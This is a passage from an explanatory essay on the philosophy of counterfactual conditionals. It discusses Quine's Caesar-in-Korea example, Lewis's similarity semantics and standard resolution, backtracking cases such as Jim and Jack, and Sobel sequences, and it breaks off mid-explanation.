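# How context settles what a counterfactual question holds fixed, and whether an AI can infer the reading the asker intends

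## Caesar in Korea: why one counterfactual question can have two true answers

A counterfactual conditional (or counterfactual) is a sentence about what would be true, or would have been true, if something were different, such as "If the alarm had rung, she would have caught the train." The "if" part is the antecedent, and the part that is said to follow from it is the consequent. People reason this way all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a pilot who, after a near-accident, thinks that he would not have begun the wrong landing if he had understood the controller. People who reason like this after a mistake tend to do better at similar tasks later.

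The answer to a counterfactual question depends on which actual facts we keep in the imagined situation, and speakers rarely list them. Two people can agree about everything that happened and still give opposite answers because they keep different facts.

Ordinary conditionals about the past do not allow two true answers in this way. The philosopher David Lewis showed the difference in *Counterfactuals* (1973) with a pair of sentences from Ernest Adams. "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is safe to say, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, then someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, and seems to require a second gunman who was ready to shoot. The first speaker takes the shooting as given and draws a conclusion about who did it, while the second imagines that day going differently and has to decide how much of what really happened to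 hold fixed.

### Which truths may join the antecedent

The material conditional, a very simple "if" used in logic, doesn't work for counterfactuals because it is true whenever its antecedent is false. In the 1940s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of a piece of butter that was never heated. It is true that the butter would have melted if someone had heated it to 150°F, and false that it would have stayed solid. The material conditional makes both conditionals true because both have a false antecedent. Goodman concluded that a counterfactual depends on some connection between its two parts. The antecedent, together with the laws of nature and some further facts, has to imply the consequent.

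The problem is the phrase "some further facts". Suppose I say that the match in my hand would have lit if I had struck it. I am reasoning from the striking, the dryness of the match, the oxygen in the room and the laws of chemistry. But another fact is that the match did not light. If I combine that fact with the striking, the oxygen and the laws, and leave out the dryness, I can conclude that the match would have been wet if I had struck it. This conclusion is absurd, even though every premise except the striking is true.

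So only some truths may be combined with the antecedent. Goodman called these truths "cotenable" with it, but he could not define cotenability without using another counterfactual, which made the definition circular. For example, the dryness of the match is cotenable with the striking if the match would still have been dry had I struck it.

Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, explained why we can't keep everything fixed except what the antecedent changes. If we try to describe a world that differs from ours only in that Caesar never crossed the Rubicon, the river where his march on Rome began, we have to decide whether he still has the same ambitions and character, whether his men got the boats ready, and whether anyone heard the oars. If we keep all of that while Caesar stays on his own bank, the description becomes contradictory. Something else has to change,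 and the antecedent alone does not determine what.

### Bombs or catapults

The best-known version of the problem also involves Caesar. The American philosopher W. V. Quine published it in 1960, adapting an example of Goodman's. In it, Julius Caesar is in command in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. Would he have used the atom bomb or catapults?

Each answer can be defended. Someone arguing that ruthless generals always reach for the strongest weapon will say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb. That speaker keeps Caesar's temperament and the weapons of 1950, but drops his ignorance of modern weapons. A teacher explaining that commanders can only fight with the methods they know will say that Caesar would have used catapults. The teacher keeps Caesar's military education and either drops the modern arsenal or leaves it unused. A pupil in that lesson who answers "the atom bomb" gives a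 wrong answer to the teacher's question, even though the pupil has made no mistake about Rome or Korea.

Quine thought the hearer can only guess which facts to keep, from "a sympathetic sense of the fabulist's purpose" (quoted in Rieger 2017, *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*). He thought we are likelier to hear the sentence about the bomb because it fits a lesson that somebody might want to teach. He took this as a reason for pessimism, because he held that a sentence has no place in a strict scientific language if its truth depends on what the speaker is trying to dramatise.

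### Closeness between possible worlds

Most philosophers since then have been less pessimistic, largely because of the possible-worlds account that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and Lewis developed in the following years. A possible world is a way things could be, down to the last detail, and the actual world is one of them.

Stalnaker began with a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey about how people argue over an "if". On this account, you add the antecedent to your beliefs, make whatever changes you need to stay consistent, and see whether you now accept the consequent. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2025) describes how Stalnaker then replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. The counterfactual is true if the consequent is true in the world where the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. Lewis opened his book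 with a similar reading of "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". It means that kangaroos topple over in any situation where they have no tails and which resembles the actual one as closely as having no tails permits.

To make this exact, one needs a similarity ordering: a ranking of possible worlds by how close they are to the actual world. Lewis's truth condition then goes as follows. "If it were that A, it would be that C" is true just in case

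1. there is no possible world where A is true, or
2. some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

The first clause makes any counterfactual with an impossible antecedent trivially true. (Lewis also allowed that some worlds might be so remote that we should ignore them, though he could think of no very convincing cases.) The second clause covers counterfactuals with possible antecedents, and explains why we have to consider more remote worlds for some suppositions than for others. Worlds with a different law of gravity are irrelevant when I wonder what would have happened had I let go of my pen, but I would be wrong to leave them out when I wonder what would have happened had the planets travelled in spirals.

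Lewis phrased his condition as "closer than any" to avoid Stalnaker's assumption that there is always exactly one closest world where the antecedent is true. Suppose I were over seven feet tall. For any height above seven feet, there is a lower one, still above seven feet, that is nearer to my real height, so perhaps there is no closest world. In other cases there may be two. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and perhaps neither possibility is closer to the actual world. On Lewis's condition, it is then false that they would have been French and false that they would have been Italian, but true that they would have been one or the other. Stalnaker holds that the first two claims are neither true nor false.

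Ranking worlds is another way of choosing facts, so it still bears on Goodman's question. *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (Lewis 1981) proves this for the simple case where the number of worlds is finite. Suppose we choose some true propositions as premises, and count one world as closer than another if it makes true every premise that the other does and at least one more. This ordering gives the same verdict on every counterfactual as we would reach by combining the antecedent with as many of the premises as we consistently can, and considering every way of doing so. The paper also proves that for every ordering there is a set of premises that yields it.

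The commander in Korea knew about the atom bomb, while Caesar knew only the weapons of his own day. Both facts are true, but if we suppose that Caesar was the commander in Korea, we can hold only one of them fixed.

We can compare just two worlds where Caesar commands in Korea: a bomb world, where he knows what a commander of 1950 knew and uses the atom bomb, and a catapult world, where he knows what he knew in Gaul and uses catapults. A similarity ordering that holds fixed what a commander of 1950 knew ranks the bomb world closer to the actual world, while one that holds fixed what Caesar knew in Gaul ranks the catapult world closer.

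| Fact held fixed | Closer world | "He would have used the atom bomb" | "He would have used catapults" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander in Korea knew about the atom bomb | Bomb world | True | False |
| Caesar knew only the weapons of his own day | Catapult world | False | True |

In the first row, the sentence about the bomb is true by the second clause of the truth condition, because a world where Caesar commands and uses the bomb is closer than the only world where he commands and does not. The sentence about catapults is false by the same clause, because the only world that would support it is further away than a world that counts against it. In the second row the order of closeness is reversed, so the sentence about catapults is true and the sentence about the bomb is false.

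No ordering of these two worlds makes both sentences true, because one sentence requires the bomb world to be closer than the catapult world and the other requires the reverse. If the two facts count equally, neither world is closer, and by Lewis's condition neither sentence is true. Anyone who asserts both sentences under one ordering has to accept that the closest world is a third one, where Caesar uses both weapons, and neither the moralist nor the teacher meant that. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, remarked that it is "right to say either, though not to say both together".

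### Vagueness, and some things that resemble it

Lewis explains the Caesar pair by saying that similarity between worlds is vague and that the context of a conversation partly resolves the vagueness. In the opening pages of his book, he already called counterfactuals "notoriously vague", but wrote that a clear account of them is still possible if it contains a parameter that speakers fix only within rough limits on any given occasion. That parameter is the similarity ordering. Overall similarity depends on many particular likenesses and differences, weighted by how important we take each to be, and those judgments of importance change from one occasion to the next. Lewis compared this with similarity between cities, in a passage that Rieger quotes. Whether Seattle resembles San Francisco more closely than it resembles Los Angeles depends on how much one cares about climate, architecture or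 politics.

Lewis thought that context picks out the weights through people's matching expectations about what will count as important in a conversation, and their expectations about each other's expectations. He thought these were often firm enough to prevent misunderstanding. The topic of the teacher's lesson would be enough to establish them, but a joke can upset them. *Counterpossibles and Similarity* opens with a joke it credits to the American television host David Letterman, who asked his audience whether Abraham Lincoln, if he were alive today, would be writing his memoirs of the Civil War, advising the president, or desperately clawing at the inside of his coffin. The first two suggestions lead the audience to hold Lincoln's character and career fixed and forget about his burial, but the third puts the burial back among the facts held fixed.

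In most conversations, people use a default reading, David Lewis's "standard resolution", which keeps the past as it was up to the time of the antecedent. Karen Lewis notes in *Counterfactuals and Knowledge* that philosophers have traditionally treated cases like Caesar's as exceptions to a fairly stable way of finding the closest worlds. She thinks context matters much more widely, and that closeness depends on relevance to the conversation as well as on similarity.

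The word "partly" in David Lewis's thesis matters, because a context can rule out the catapults and still leave a good deal open. Suppose everyone agrees to give Caesar the knowledge of a modern general. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded for the first part of the war, had that knowledge and did not use the bomb, since only President Truman could authorise it. If we keep Truman's authority in place, Caesar would have used neither catapults nor the bomb. The moralist presumably means us to ignore the president, but may never have thought about it.

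A question can be hard to answer simply because we don't know the facts. Lewis gave the example "If I looked in my pocket, I would find a penny", which is true or false depending on whether there is a penny in his pocket. Someone who doesn't know may be unable to say which, but the sentence is clear and a quick look will settle it. Lewis distinguished the facts, known or unknown, from the linguistic practice and context that determine how those facts bear on the ordering. Ignorance could play some part in the Caesar case, since historians might disagree about how ruthless he was. But even with a complete biography of Caesar and a complete inventory of the arsenal, we would not know whether to say "bomb" or "catapults".

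The Caesar pair also differs from cases of ambiguity. The word "bank" has two meanings, so someone who says that Caesar would have been safer if he had stayed near the bank might be talking about a river or about money, and can clear up the confusion by saying which meaning they intend. In the Caesar pair, every word, including "command", "Korea" and "use", means the same to the moralist as to the teacher. A dictionary couldn't list the possible readings, since there are as many as there are combinations of facts to hold fixed.

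Some sentences depend on context in a simple way. "I am now hungry" is true when some people say it and false when others do, and knowing who is speaking and when is enough to settle what is being claimed. Rieger points out that counterfactuals are harder to settle, because what is being claimed depends on what the speaker intends. That may stay hidden however much we know about the setting, and the speaker may have nothing definite in mind. Rieger begins his paper with a very old joke about a boy on his first date whose father has told him to talk about food, family and philosophy. The boy asks the girl whether she likes potato pancakes and then whether she has a sister. She says no to both, so he turns to philosophy and asks whether her sister would like potato pancakes if she had one.

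Words like "tall" and "bald" are vague in the strict sense, because usage permits many ways of drawing the line and selects none of them. Lewis stretched the word slightly by using "vagueness" for the whole phenomenon, including the jump from bombs to catapults. We hesitate over a borderline case of baldness, but the moralist and the teacher are both quite sure of their answers. It seems clearer to say that the choice between their two readings depends on context, and that vagueness is whatever context leaves unsettled, as with the question about Truman. Lewis's theory can accommodate both. In his 1981 paper he allowed that practice and context may determine a whole class of orderings instead of a single one. A counterfactual is then definitely true if it is true on every ordering in the class. If it is true on some orderings and false on others, as in the Truman case, there is no definite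 answer until somebody narrows the class.

### Can something so loose explain anything?

An obvious complaint is that this account replaces one obscure thing with another. Counterfactuals puzzled us because we could not say which facts to hold fixed. On this account, we hold fixed whatever the most similar worlds keep, but which worlds count as most similar changes with our interests. Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in a passage that Hájek quotes.

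Lewis himself raised the objection that comparative similarity may be "hopelessly imprecise" unless one names a definite respect of comparison. He replied that its imprecision is "all to the good", because counterfactuals are imprecise too. Two imprecise notions can reliably vary together, and a theory can describe the connection between them exactly. We also compare cities, people and philosophies without first agreeing on a single respect, and we often understand each other.

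This is a good answer to the complaint as it stands. Counterfactuals are vague, so a vague analysis of them can be correct, and this one is vague in the right place. Changing the weight given to Caesar's knowledge changes the verdict, just as it does in real conversations. But the analysis does little to predict whether particular counterfactuals are true in particular contexts, as Lewis acknowledged when he called the truth condition "only a skeleton". A separate worry is that he fitted the similarity ordering to the verdicts he wanted, since he told his readers to work out the right ordering from the counterfactuals they already accept.

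The basic structure of the similarity theory settles some matters of logic, however the worlds are ordered. Two counterfactuals with the same antecedent entail one that joins their consequents, so nobody can assert both Caesar sentences in one context without implying that he would have used both weapons. But "if A, would C" does not entail "if A and B, would C". The match would have lit if I had struck it, but it does not follow that it would have lit if I had soaked it and struck it. Many philosophers have counted such results in favour of the theory. Hájek objects that similarity has no part in them, because ranking the worlds by beauty or smelliness and looking only at the top of the ranking makes the same patterns of inference valid and invalid. He grants that the similarity account is still the orthodox view, but wants to replace it with one based on the chance of the consequent given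 the antecedent. His point weakens the support that Lewis could draw from logic, but not the evidence from cases like Caesar's, where people's answers depend on what they take to be important.

A more technical difficulty is how similarities in particular respects combine into overall similarity. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, set out the steps that Lewis's account seems to require. Someone asserts a counterfactual in a context, and the context determines which respects of similarity matter. Each respect gives a ranking of worlds, these rankings combine into one, and the combined ranking determines whether the counterfactual is true. It is unclear how the rankings combine. Morreau, in *Trouble with Overall Similarity* (2010), complains that philosophers have offered "only metaphors", such as Lewis's comparison with adding vectors.

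To see how things can go wrong, suppose there is a third world besides the bomb world and the catapult world. In this artillery world, Caesar fights with ordinary modern guns. Suppose also that three respects matter equally.

- Caesar's knowledge: the catapult world comes closest to the facts, then artillery, then the bomb.
- The weapons that armies really fired in Korea: artillery comes first, then the bomb, then catapults.
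- Caesar's readiness to use the strongest weapon he can: the bomb comes first, then catapults (the strongest he knows of), and artillery last, since there he leaves a stronger weapon in store.

If the majority of respects decides each pair, catapults beat artillery by two to one, artillery beats the bomb, and the bomb beats catapults. This is a cycle, so there is no ordering.

Other voting methods share this fault with majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining several rankings into one can meet four conditions together. The method must work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity, rank any two options by looking only at how the separate rankings place those two, and not let any single ranking always determine the result. Kroedel and Huber replace voters with respects of similarity and candidates with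 worlds, and show that the proof still applies. They propose recording how much closer one world is than another in each respect, rather than only which is closer. That extra information is enough to avoid Arrow's result. Some philosophers see the difficulty of comparing one respect with another as a further obstacle, but Kroedel and Huber think it is just ordinary vagueness. If they are right, Lewis's picture survives, though it requires more of our judgements of similarity than he first suggested.

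Others have doubted that a theory of this kind gives truth conditions at all. Rieger reports an argument by the philosopher John Mackie about a wet match. Whether the match would have failed to light if you had struck it depends on whether the closest world is one where you strike it wet or one where you, being a careful person, dry it first. Mackie concluded that the theory gives only the conditions under which a speaker will accept the sentence, and that these depend on which features of the world the speaker chooses to retain. Stalnaker replied that the bare sentence may have no definite truth condition, but the claim a speaker makes with it in a given context has one. For the same reason, the moralist and the teacher do not contradict each other when one says that Caesar would have used the bomb and the other that he would have used catapults, because their claims are about different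 ranges of worlds.

Philosophers still dispute whether such claims belong in science. Bas van Fraassen argued that they do not, because scientific theories imply nothing about the context of a conversation. Stalnaker answered that scientists rely on context anyway, for instance when they say "all" without specifying which things they mean. Rieger is not persuaded, because a sentence with "all" or "now" can usually be rewritten so that it no longer depends on context, whereas there is no limit to how complicated the facts that a speaker may keep or drop in a counterfactual can be. Lewis had already conceded in 1973 that counterfactuals based on similarity have no place in the language of the exact sciences. We can improve the original question about Caesar by asking what he would have done in Korea if he had known everything that MacArthur knew. That rules out the catapults, but we would still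 have to decide what to assume about Truman.

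## Jim and Jack's quarrel: when the past is held fixed and when it is not

The question about Caesar in Korea may well have no normal answer. Most everyday counterfactuals do have one, because people usually hold the past fixed. Lewis used an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing to show how strong this habit is and how a speaker can break it.

Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems clear that Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask a favour of someone he has just quarrelled with. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

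Jim is too proud to ask Jack for help after a quarrel, so anyone who supposes that he asks must give up either the quarrel or the pride. Someone who says that Jack would refuse keeps the quarrel and supposes that Jim swallows his pride, while someone who says that Jack would help keeps the pride and gives up the quarrel. Both hold fixed that Jack is generous except when he is angry. Lewis calls the second speaker's reasoning backtracking, because it starts from a supposed change and works back to how its earlier causes would have had to differ.

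### The standard resolution

Lewis sees the same vagueness here as in the Caesar example, except that here one similarity ordering has priority. We ordinarily rank worlds so that later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. Under this standard resolution of the vagueness, the backtracking argument about Jim is mistaken. If Jim had asked, yesterday would have been just the same, and his pride would somehow have failed to stop him.

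Special contexts can favour a different ordering. When someone puts forward a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to an ordering on which the speaker could be right, and Lewis agrees that we may then truly say that Jack would help. But the switch does not last. If someone then wonders whether Jim is losing anything by being too proud to ask, we will probably say no, since Jack would refuse, and without noticing we are holding the quarrel fixed again. Lewis uses the name "backtracking counterfactual" only for sentences like "If Jim asked today, there would have been no quarrel yesterday", which may be true under a special resolution but are false under the standard one.

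Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives a second example, taken from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A man, also called Frank, is in a room on the tenth floor with no net below. Without any further context, we would say that he would get badly hurt if he jumped out of the window. Frank replies that he is sensible and would never jump without making sure there was a net, so he would be fine. Kment thinks this might well convince us, but only because Frank has set up the context for it. Our first answer holds fixed the absence of a net, while Frank's holds fixed his good sense. If we want to know whether the window needs a lock, Frank's answer doesn't help, however well he argues for it.

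Khoo gives a similar case in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*. You watch your friend Smith stand at the edge of a twenty-storey roof and then step back. You are relieved, because he would have died if he had jumped. A bystander, Beth, points out that Smith is rational, wants to live and could see the ground, so he would have jumped only if there had been a net. You may find nothing wrong with her argument, but it gives you no reason to think your relief was misplaced.

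Lewis mentions a practical reason for holding the past fixed, which he credits to Jonathan Bennett. If we allowed much backtracking, we would know far too little to work out which counterfactuals are true. Khoo offers a different explanation, based on how we interpret speakers. As time goes on, fewer courses of history remain open. Someone who says that Smith would have died is making a claim about all the relevant ways he might have jumped, so the claim is more likely to be true if history branches off late and leaves fewer of them. Since we assume that people try to speak truly, we normally choose a late branch. Oddly, this implies that "Smith might have lived" should favour an early branch, because one possibility is enough to support it. Khoo accepts this, at least for one meaning of "might".

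### Ranking the worlds where Jim asks

Lewis considered building the priority of the past into his theory, by stipulating that the worlds that matter are exactly like ours until shortly before the antecedent, but he rejected the idea. The stipulation doesn't cover suppositions that concern no particular time, such as the one about kangaroos without tails. It also rules out any dependence of the past on the present, even in stories about time travel. Kment remarks that if I travel to 1600 in a time machine with a dial, it seems right to say that I would have arrived in 1500 had I set the dial to 1500. Lewis looked instead for a similarity ordering that gives the same results in ordinary cases.

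Our offhand judgements of similarity do not give those results. Kit Fine had objected that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, although a world where the signal dies in the wire is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered that counterfactuals depend on a different kind of similarity, which he described with a ranked list. The most important consideration comes first:

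1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, however much we care about them.

Lewis assumes that the laws are deterministic, meaning that two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. Jim doesn't actually ask, so in a world where he does, either one of our laws is broken or the whole of history is different. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, finds both options unattractive, because it seems true that if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the universe would have begun in the same way. Lewis accepts the broken law, but it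 is only a law of our world, and the world where the violation happens may have slightly different laws of its own.

The table compares five worlds where Jim asks for help. Four correspond to worlds Lewis describes for Nixon. The no-quarrel world is an addition and seems to be the one a backtracking speaker has in mind.

| World | What happens | Violations of actual law | Exact match with actual history |
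|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heart | A few extra neurons fire in Jim's brain this morning; he asks, and Jack refuses | One small | Until this morning |
| No quarrel | A tiny change yesterday keeps the two from quarrelling; Jim asks, and Jack helps | One small | Until yesterday |
| Lawful | Jim asks, and everything obeys the actual laws | None | At no time |
| Lost words | Jim has a change of heart and asks, but the sound dies away before it reaches Jack | Two small | Until this morning |
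| Cover-up | The sound dies away, and so does every other trace of the request, including Jim's memory of it | One small, one very large | Until this morning, and again soon after the request |

The cover-up world drops out first, because no amount of exact match makes up for a very large violation. Exact match comes next, and the lawful world has none, since it differs from ours at every moment back into the remote past. The no-quarrel world and the change-of-heart world contain one small violation each, but the no-quarrel world stops matching ours a day earlier, so it is further away. The lost-words world matches ours for as long as the change-of-heart world does, but it needs a second small violation. Its only gain is that the rest of the day goes roughly as it really did, which counts for little or nothing. The change-of-heart world is therefore the closest of the five, and in that world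 Jack refuses.

The list doesn't mention the past or the future. Lewis thinks the past comes out fixed because, in worlds like ours, an event leaves more traces than any small event could remove. A few neurons are enough to make Jim ask, but once he has asked, there are traces of it in the air, in two people's memories and in countless other places. Daniel Dohrn describes a counterargument by Adam Elga that a small violation is sometimes enough to bring a world back into exact agreement with ours.

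The exact match has to end a little before the request, and Lewis calls the interval between the two the transition period. Without it, Jim would be sitting at home one moment and standing at Jack's door in mid-sentence the next. Lewis gives the example of a matchstick that lies a foot from the striking surface until the moment we suppose someone strikes it, so that it would have to travel a foot in no time. He therefore lets the immediate past depend on the antecedent, though not in any definite way. Jim might have walked over or telephoned, and there may be no fact about which he would have done.

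Đorđević and Ostojić argue in *Transition Periods and Miracles* that Lewis needs neither the transition period nor the small violation that starts it, and that an abrupt change at the time of the antecedent would work as well. Khoo discusses an example of Bennett's that makes this hard to accept. A dam bursts and the water kills people in their cars on a low road. If there had been no cars on the road just then, nobody would have died. When we say this, we imagine that the drivers had stayed away, and it would be bizarre to add that their cars would have vanished as the water arrived.

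### An objection from a lottery

Kment objects to the weight Lewis gives to exact match. In his example, a sealed box contains three random devices, A, B and C. Pressing a button sends a signal to A, which passes it at random to B or C. Whichever of the two receives the signal picks the winning lottery ticket at random, with every ticket equally likely, and a display outside the box shows the result. On this occasion A sends the signal to B, and ticket 17 wins.

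There seems to be no reason to think that ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C, and almost everyone Kment asked agreed. But there is a possible world where the signal goes to C and C happens to pick 17 too. Outside the box, that world is exactly like ours for the rest of time, whereas a world with a different winner soon differs from ours in many ways. If large regions of exact match count for as much as Lewis thinks, the world where 17 wins is closer to ours, and so it is true that 17 would still have won.

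The result does sometimes count. Suppose you were watching the draw on television, hundreds of miles away, and had just turned down an offer of ticket 17. Most people agree that if you had bought it, you would have won. Kment explains the difference by how the result is caused. Your decision has no effect on the draw, so the result would have come about in the same way if you had bought the ticket. If the signal had gone to C, the same result would have come about differently.

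A defender of Lewis can reply that Lewis drew up his list for deterministic worlds, whereas this lottery depends on chance. Schwarz makes this point in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* about similar cases that critics have used against the list. The reply protects the list as Lewis first stated it, but he later extended his account to worlds with chance. Exact match still carries great weight there, so the extended account is still open to the objection.

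Kment responds by revising the ranking so that a fact two worlds share makes them closer only if it has the same causal history in both. This handles both lottery sentences and does not change the verdict about Jim, since yesterday's quarrel has the same causes in the change-of-heart world as in ours. Lewis could not have adopted the revision without giving up his aim of explaining causation in terms of counterfactuals, because that aim ruled out using causes to explain closeness. The revision looks like an improvement for anyone who does not share that aim.

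### What a backtracking speaker keeps

The list gives only the standard reading. Lewis asked his readers to ignore the other one and never ranked the worlds for it. We might try letting the avoidance of small violations outrank exact match, but then the lawful world would be closest, and its whole past is different. Jim may have grown up humble there, or never have met Jack. Khoo rejects a reordered list for this reason, because it produces "far too much backtracking". (Khoo swaps the third and fourth items, which would leave exact match more important than either. To get this result, the second and third have to change places.)

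Khoo reports a more promising suggestion from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, to add a new item at the top of Lewis's list: hold fixed whatever the context treats as beyond question. If Jim's pride is beyond question, the change-of-heart world is no longer a candidate. But holding his pride fixed does not by itself single out the no-quarrel world. Jim could also ask with his pride intact if Jack had come round this morning to apologise, in which case Jack would help him despite the quarrel, or if Jim had forgotten the quarrel, in which case Jack would refuse. A speaker who concludes that there would have been no quarrel must therefore also be assuming that Jim remembers his quarrels and that the two have not made up. Khoo doubts that we can explain why a context puts some facts beyond question and not others, and wonders whether we would still need the rest of Lewis's list if we could.

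### Cues that the past is open

The clearest cue is the backtracking argument, because it shows the hearer which facts to hold fixed. Beth mentioned that Smith was rational, wanted to live and could see the ground, and we concluded that there would have been a net. If she had said instead that he was rational and could see that there was no net, we would have concluded that he would have wanted to die. Khoo adds that once Beth has said what would have come before the jump, we take her next sentence about the jump to concern the same possibilities, since otherwise it would be irrelevant.

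A second cue is the wording. Lewis observed that in contexts that favour backtracking, we readily replace "there would have been no quarrel" with "there would have to have been no quarrel", and he admitted using this wording to lure his readers into backtracking. *Layering modalities* (Arregui 2005) tests the wording on other cases, including one in which a very cautious night guard did not push the alarm button. It sounds wrong to say that if he had pushed it, something serious would have happened. "Would have to have happened" sounds much better, because it makes us think about when such a man would push the button.

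The wording doesn't always help. In another of Arregui's examples, a distracted driver stops just short of an unfinished bridge. If he had kept going, the bridge surely wouldn't have to have been finished, since he could have driven off the end. Arregui concludes that the wording works only if some rule or regularity connects the two events, like the guard's caution or Jim's pride.

On Arregui's analysis, "there would have to have been no quarrel" means that, going by Jim's usual behaviour, no quarrel should have come before a request like this one. This does not require a different past, and the quarrel still took place in the closest worlds where Jim asks. Bennett had objected to an earlier theory of this kind that if something must have happened, then it did happen. Arregui answers that this holds when "must" is based on what we know, but not when it is based on regularities, which people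 sometimes break. If she is right, a hearer who accepts that there would have to have been no quarrel is not committed to saying that Jack would help, unless the hearer also supposes that the quarrel did not happen.

Lewis also appealed to charity. We tend to favour a reading that gives a sentence a chance of being true, which is an instance of what Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, calls accommodation. In a conversation, what people take for granted tends to adjust so that a remark comes out true or otherwise acceptable, provided nobody objects. If I tell you that all Fred's children are asleep, and you had no idea that Fred had children, you will normally assume that he does. The count in baseball does not adjust in this way, so a batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has broken the rules.

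Charity has limits. We don't switch readings merely because a sentence is false on the usual one. We need some reason to think that the speaker means something else, and enough information to work out what it is. Khoo gives the example of Sue, who says, "Ben has had breakfast," when you know that Ben has eaten nothing this morning. You think she is mistaken, and don't look for a longer period, such as the past week, that would make her remark true. In the same way, if Beth had opened the conversation by saying that Smith would have lived, we would probably have thought her wrong. If she had first agreed that there was no net, we would have been puzzled and might have asked her what she meant.

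### A bare question

So far we have considered only assertions. Suppose instead that someone who knows about the quarrel and Jim's pride asks, "If Jim asked Jack for help today, would Jack help him?" A question is neither true nor false, so we can't use charity to pick the reading that makes it true. Applying charity to the answer doesn't help either, because "yes" is true if we backtrack and "no" is true if we don't.

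Lewis's rule could still apply to questions because it includes the words "or otherwise acceptable", and a question can be unacceptable without being false. Khoo's example is "Did every living Civil War veteran attend last night's gala?", which is odd because there are no such veterans. A hearer might therefore adjust the reading so that a question makes sense. But the question about Jim makes sense on either reading, because it requires only some possible situation where he asks, and both readings allow one.

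A more loaded question would be easier to interpret. "Would Jack still be too angry to help?" presupposes the quarrel, while "What would have to have happened for Jim to ask?" prompts the hearer to backtrack. An earlier question can have a similar effect, and Khoo mentions an experiment in which people backtracked more after a question about an earlier cause. Without such a cue, the hearer should use the default reading and answer that Jack would refuse. That is a reasonable guess, but the asker may have been thinking about Jim's pride and wanted the answer that Jack would help.

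Charity becomes relevant again once the hearer replies, because a reply is an assertion. If the hearer says, "Yes, because he would only ask if they hadn't quarrelled," the asker can follow the reasoning and agree that the reply is true without learning what they wanted to know. They might then say, "No, I mean given that they've fallen out." Ball (2018), in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, argues that on Lewis's view what we say depends partly on how the conversation continues. If the same is true of questions, the asker's correction could help settle what the question originally meant, but the hearer has to answer before hearing the correction.

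## Sophie at the parade: how earlier remarks change which possibilities count

Anyone who hears the question about Jim with no lead-in has to use the default reading. But most questions come up during a conversation, and a remark just before the question can make a good answer sound wrong, even when everyone agrees with the remark.

The standard example is about a baseball fan called Sophie, who stayed away when the New York Mets held a parade with the pitcher Pedro Martínez. Two sentences about her both seem true:

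- The plain sentence: "If Sophie had gone to the parade, she would have seen Pedro."
- The tall-person sentence: "If Sophie had gone but got stuck behind someone tall, she would have missed Pedro."

We can say the plain sentence first and then add the tall-person sentence with a "but". If we say the tall-person sentence first and then add, "But if Sophie had gone, she would have seen Pedro", we seem to contradict ourselves.

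With Caesar and Jim, speakers disagreed about which of two actual facts to keep. Sophie wasn't at the parade, so there is no actual fact about where she stood in the crowd to keep. Both sentences hold fixed her height, the route and Pedro's presence, so the only thing left to settle is which of the ways she could have gone to the parade count.

### Why David Lewis used such pairs

On the once popular strict view, a counterfactual covers every accessible world where its antecedent is true, and the context determines which worlds are accessible. The plain sentence means that Sophie sees Pedro in every accessible world where she goes, and the tall-person sentence means that she misses him in every accessible world where she goes and gets stuck. If she gets stuck in any accessible world, the sentences can't both be true, because she would have to both see Pedro and miss him there. If she gets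 stuck in none, the tall-person sentence is true only because it covers no worlds, and "If she had gone and got stuck behind a tall person, she would have seen Pedro" is true for the same reason.

Lewis thought this refuted the strict view. He learned of such pairs from the philosopher J. Howard Sobel, and philosophers now call them Sobel sequences. His own theory allows both sentences in such a pair to be true. Consider three worlds: the actual one, where Sophie stays at home; a clear-view world, where she goes and sees Pedro; and a blocked world, where she goes, gets stuck and misses him. Suppose for now that the clear-view world is closer to the actual world than the blocked one. The plain sentence is true because the closest world where Sophie goes is the clear-view world, and there she sees Pedro. The tall-person sentence is also true because the closest world where she goes and gets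 stuck is the blocked world, and there she misses him.

A defender of the strict view could reply that the context changes between the two sentences, so the blocked world becomes accessible only when somebody mentions it. Lewis called this reply "defeatist" and thought it threw a regular pattern into the "wastebasket of contextually resolved vagueness" (Moss 2012, *On the Pragmatics of Counterfactuals*).

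But the similarity theory gives the same verdicts in either order. Krassnig (2022), in *Reverse Sobel Sequences*, credits the linguist Irene Heim with noticing in 1994 that the reversed order normally sounds wrong. Her observation made the reply Lewis had dismissed look more attractive.

### A horizon that only grows

Kai von Fintel in 2001 and Anthony Gillies in 2007 each revived the strict view by adding a rule for how the context changes. Sennet and Fisher (2025), in *Sobel-esque Sequences and Felicity Judgments in Philosophy of Language*, explain von Fintel's version. At any point in a conversation there is a "modal horizon", the set of worlds in play. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every world within the horizon where its antecedent holds. If the horizon contains no world where the antecedent holds, uttering the counterfactual expands it just far enough to take in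 the closest ones, along with any worlds at least as close. If we start with only the actual world in play, the two orders go like this:

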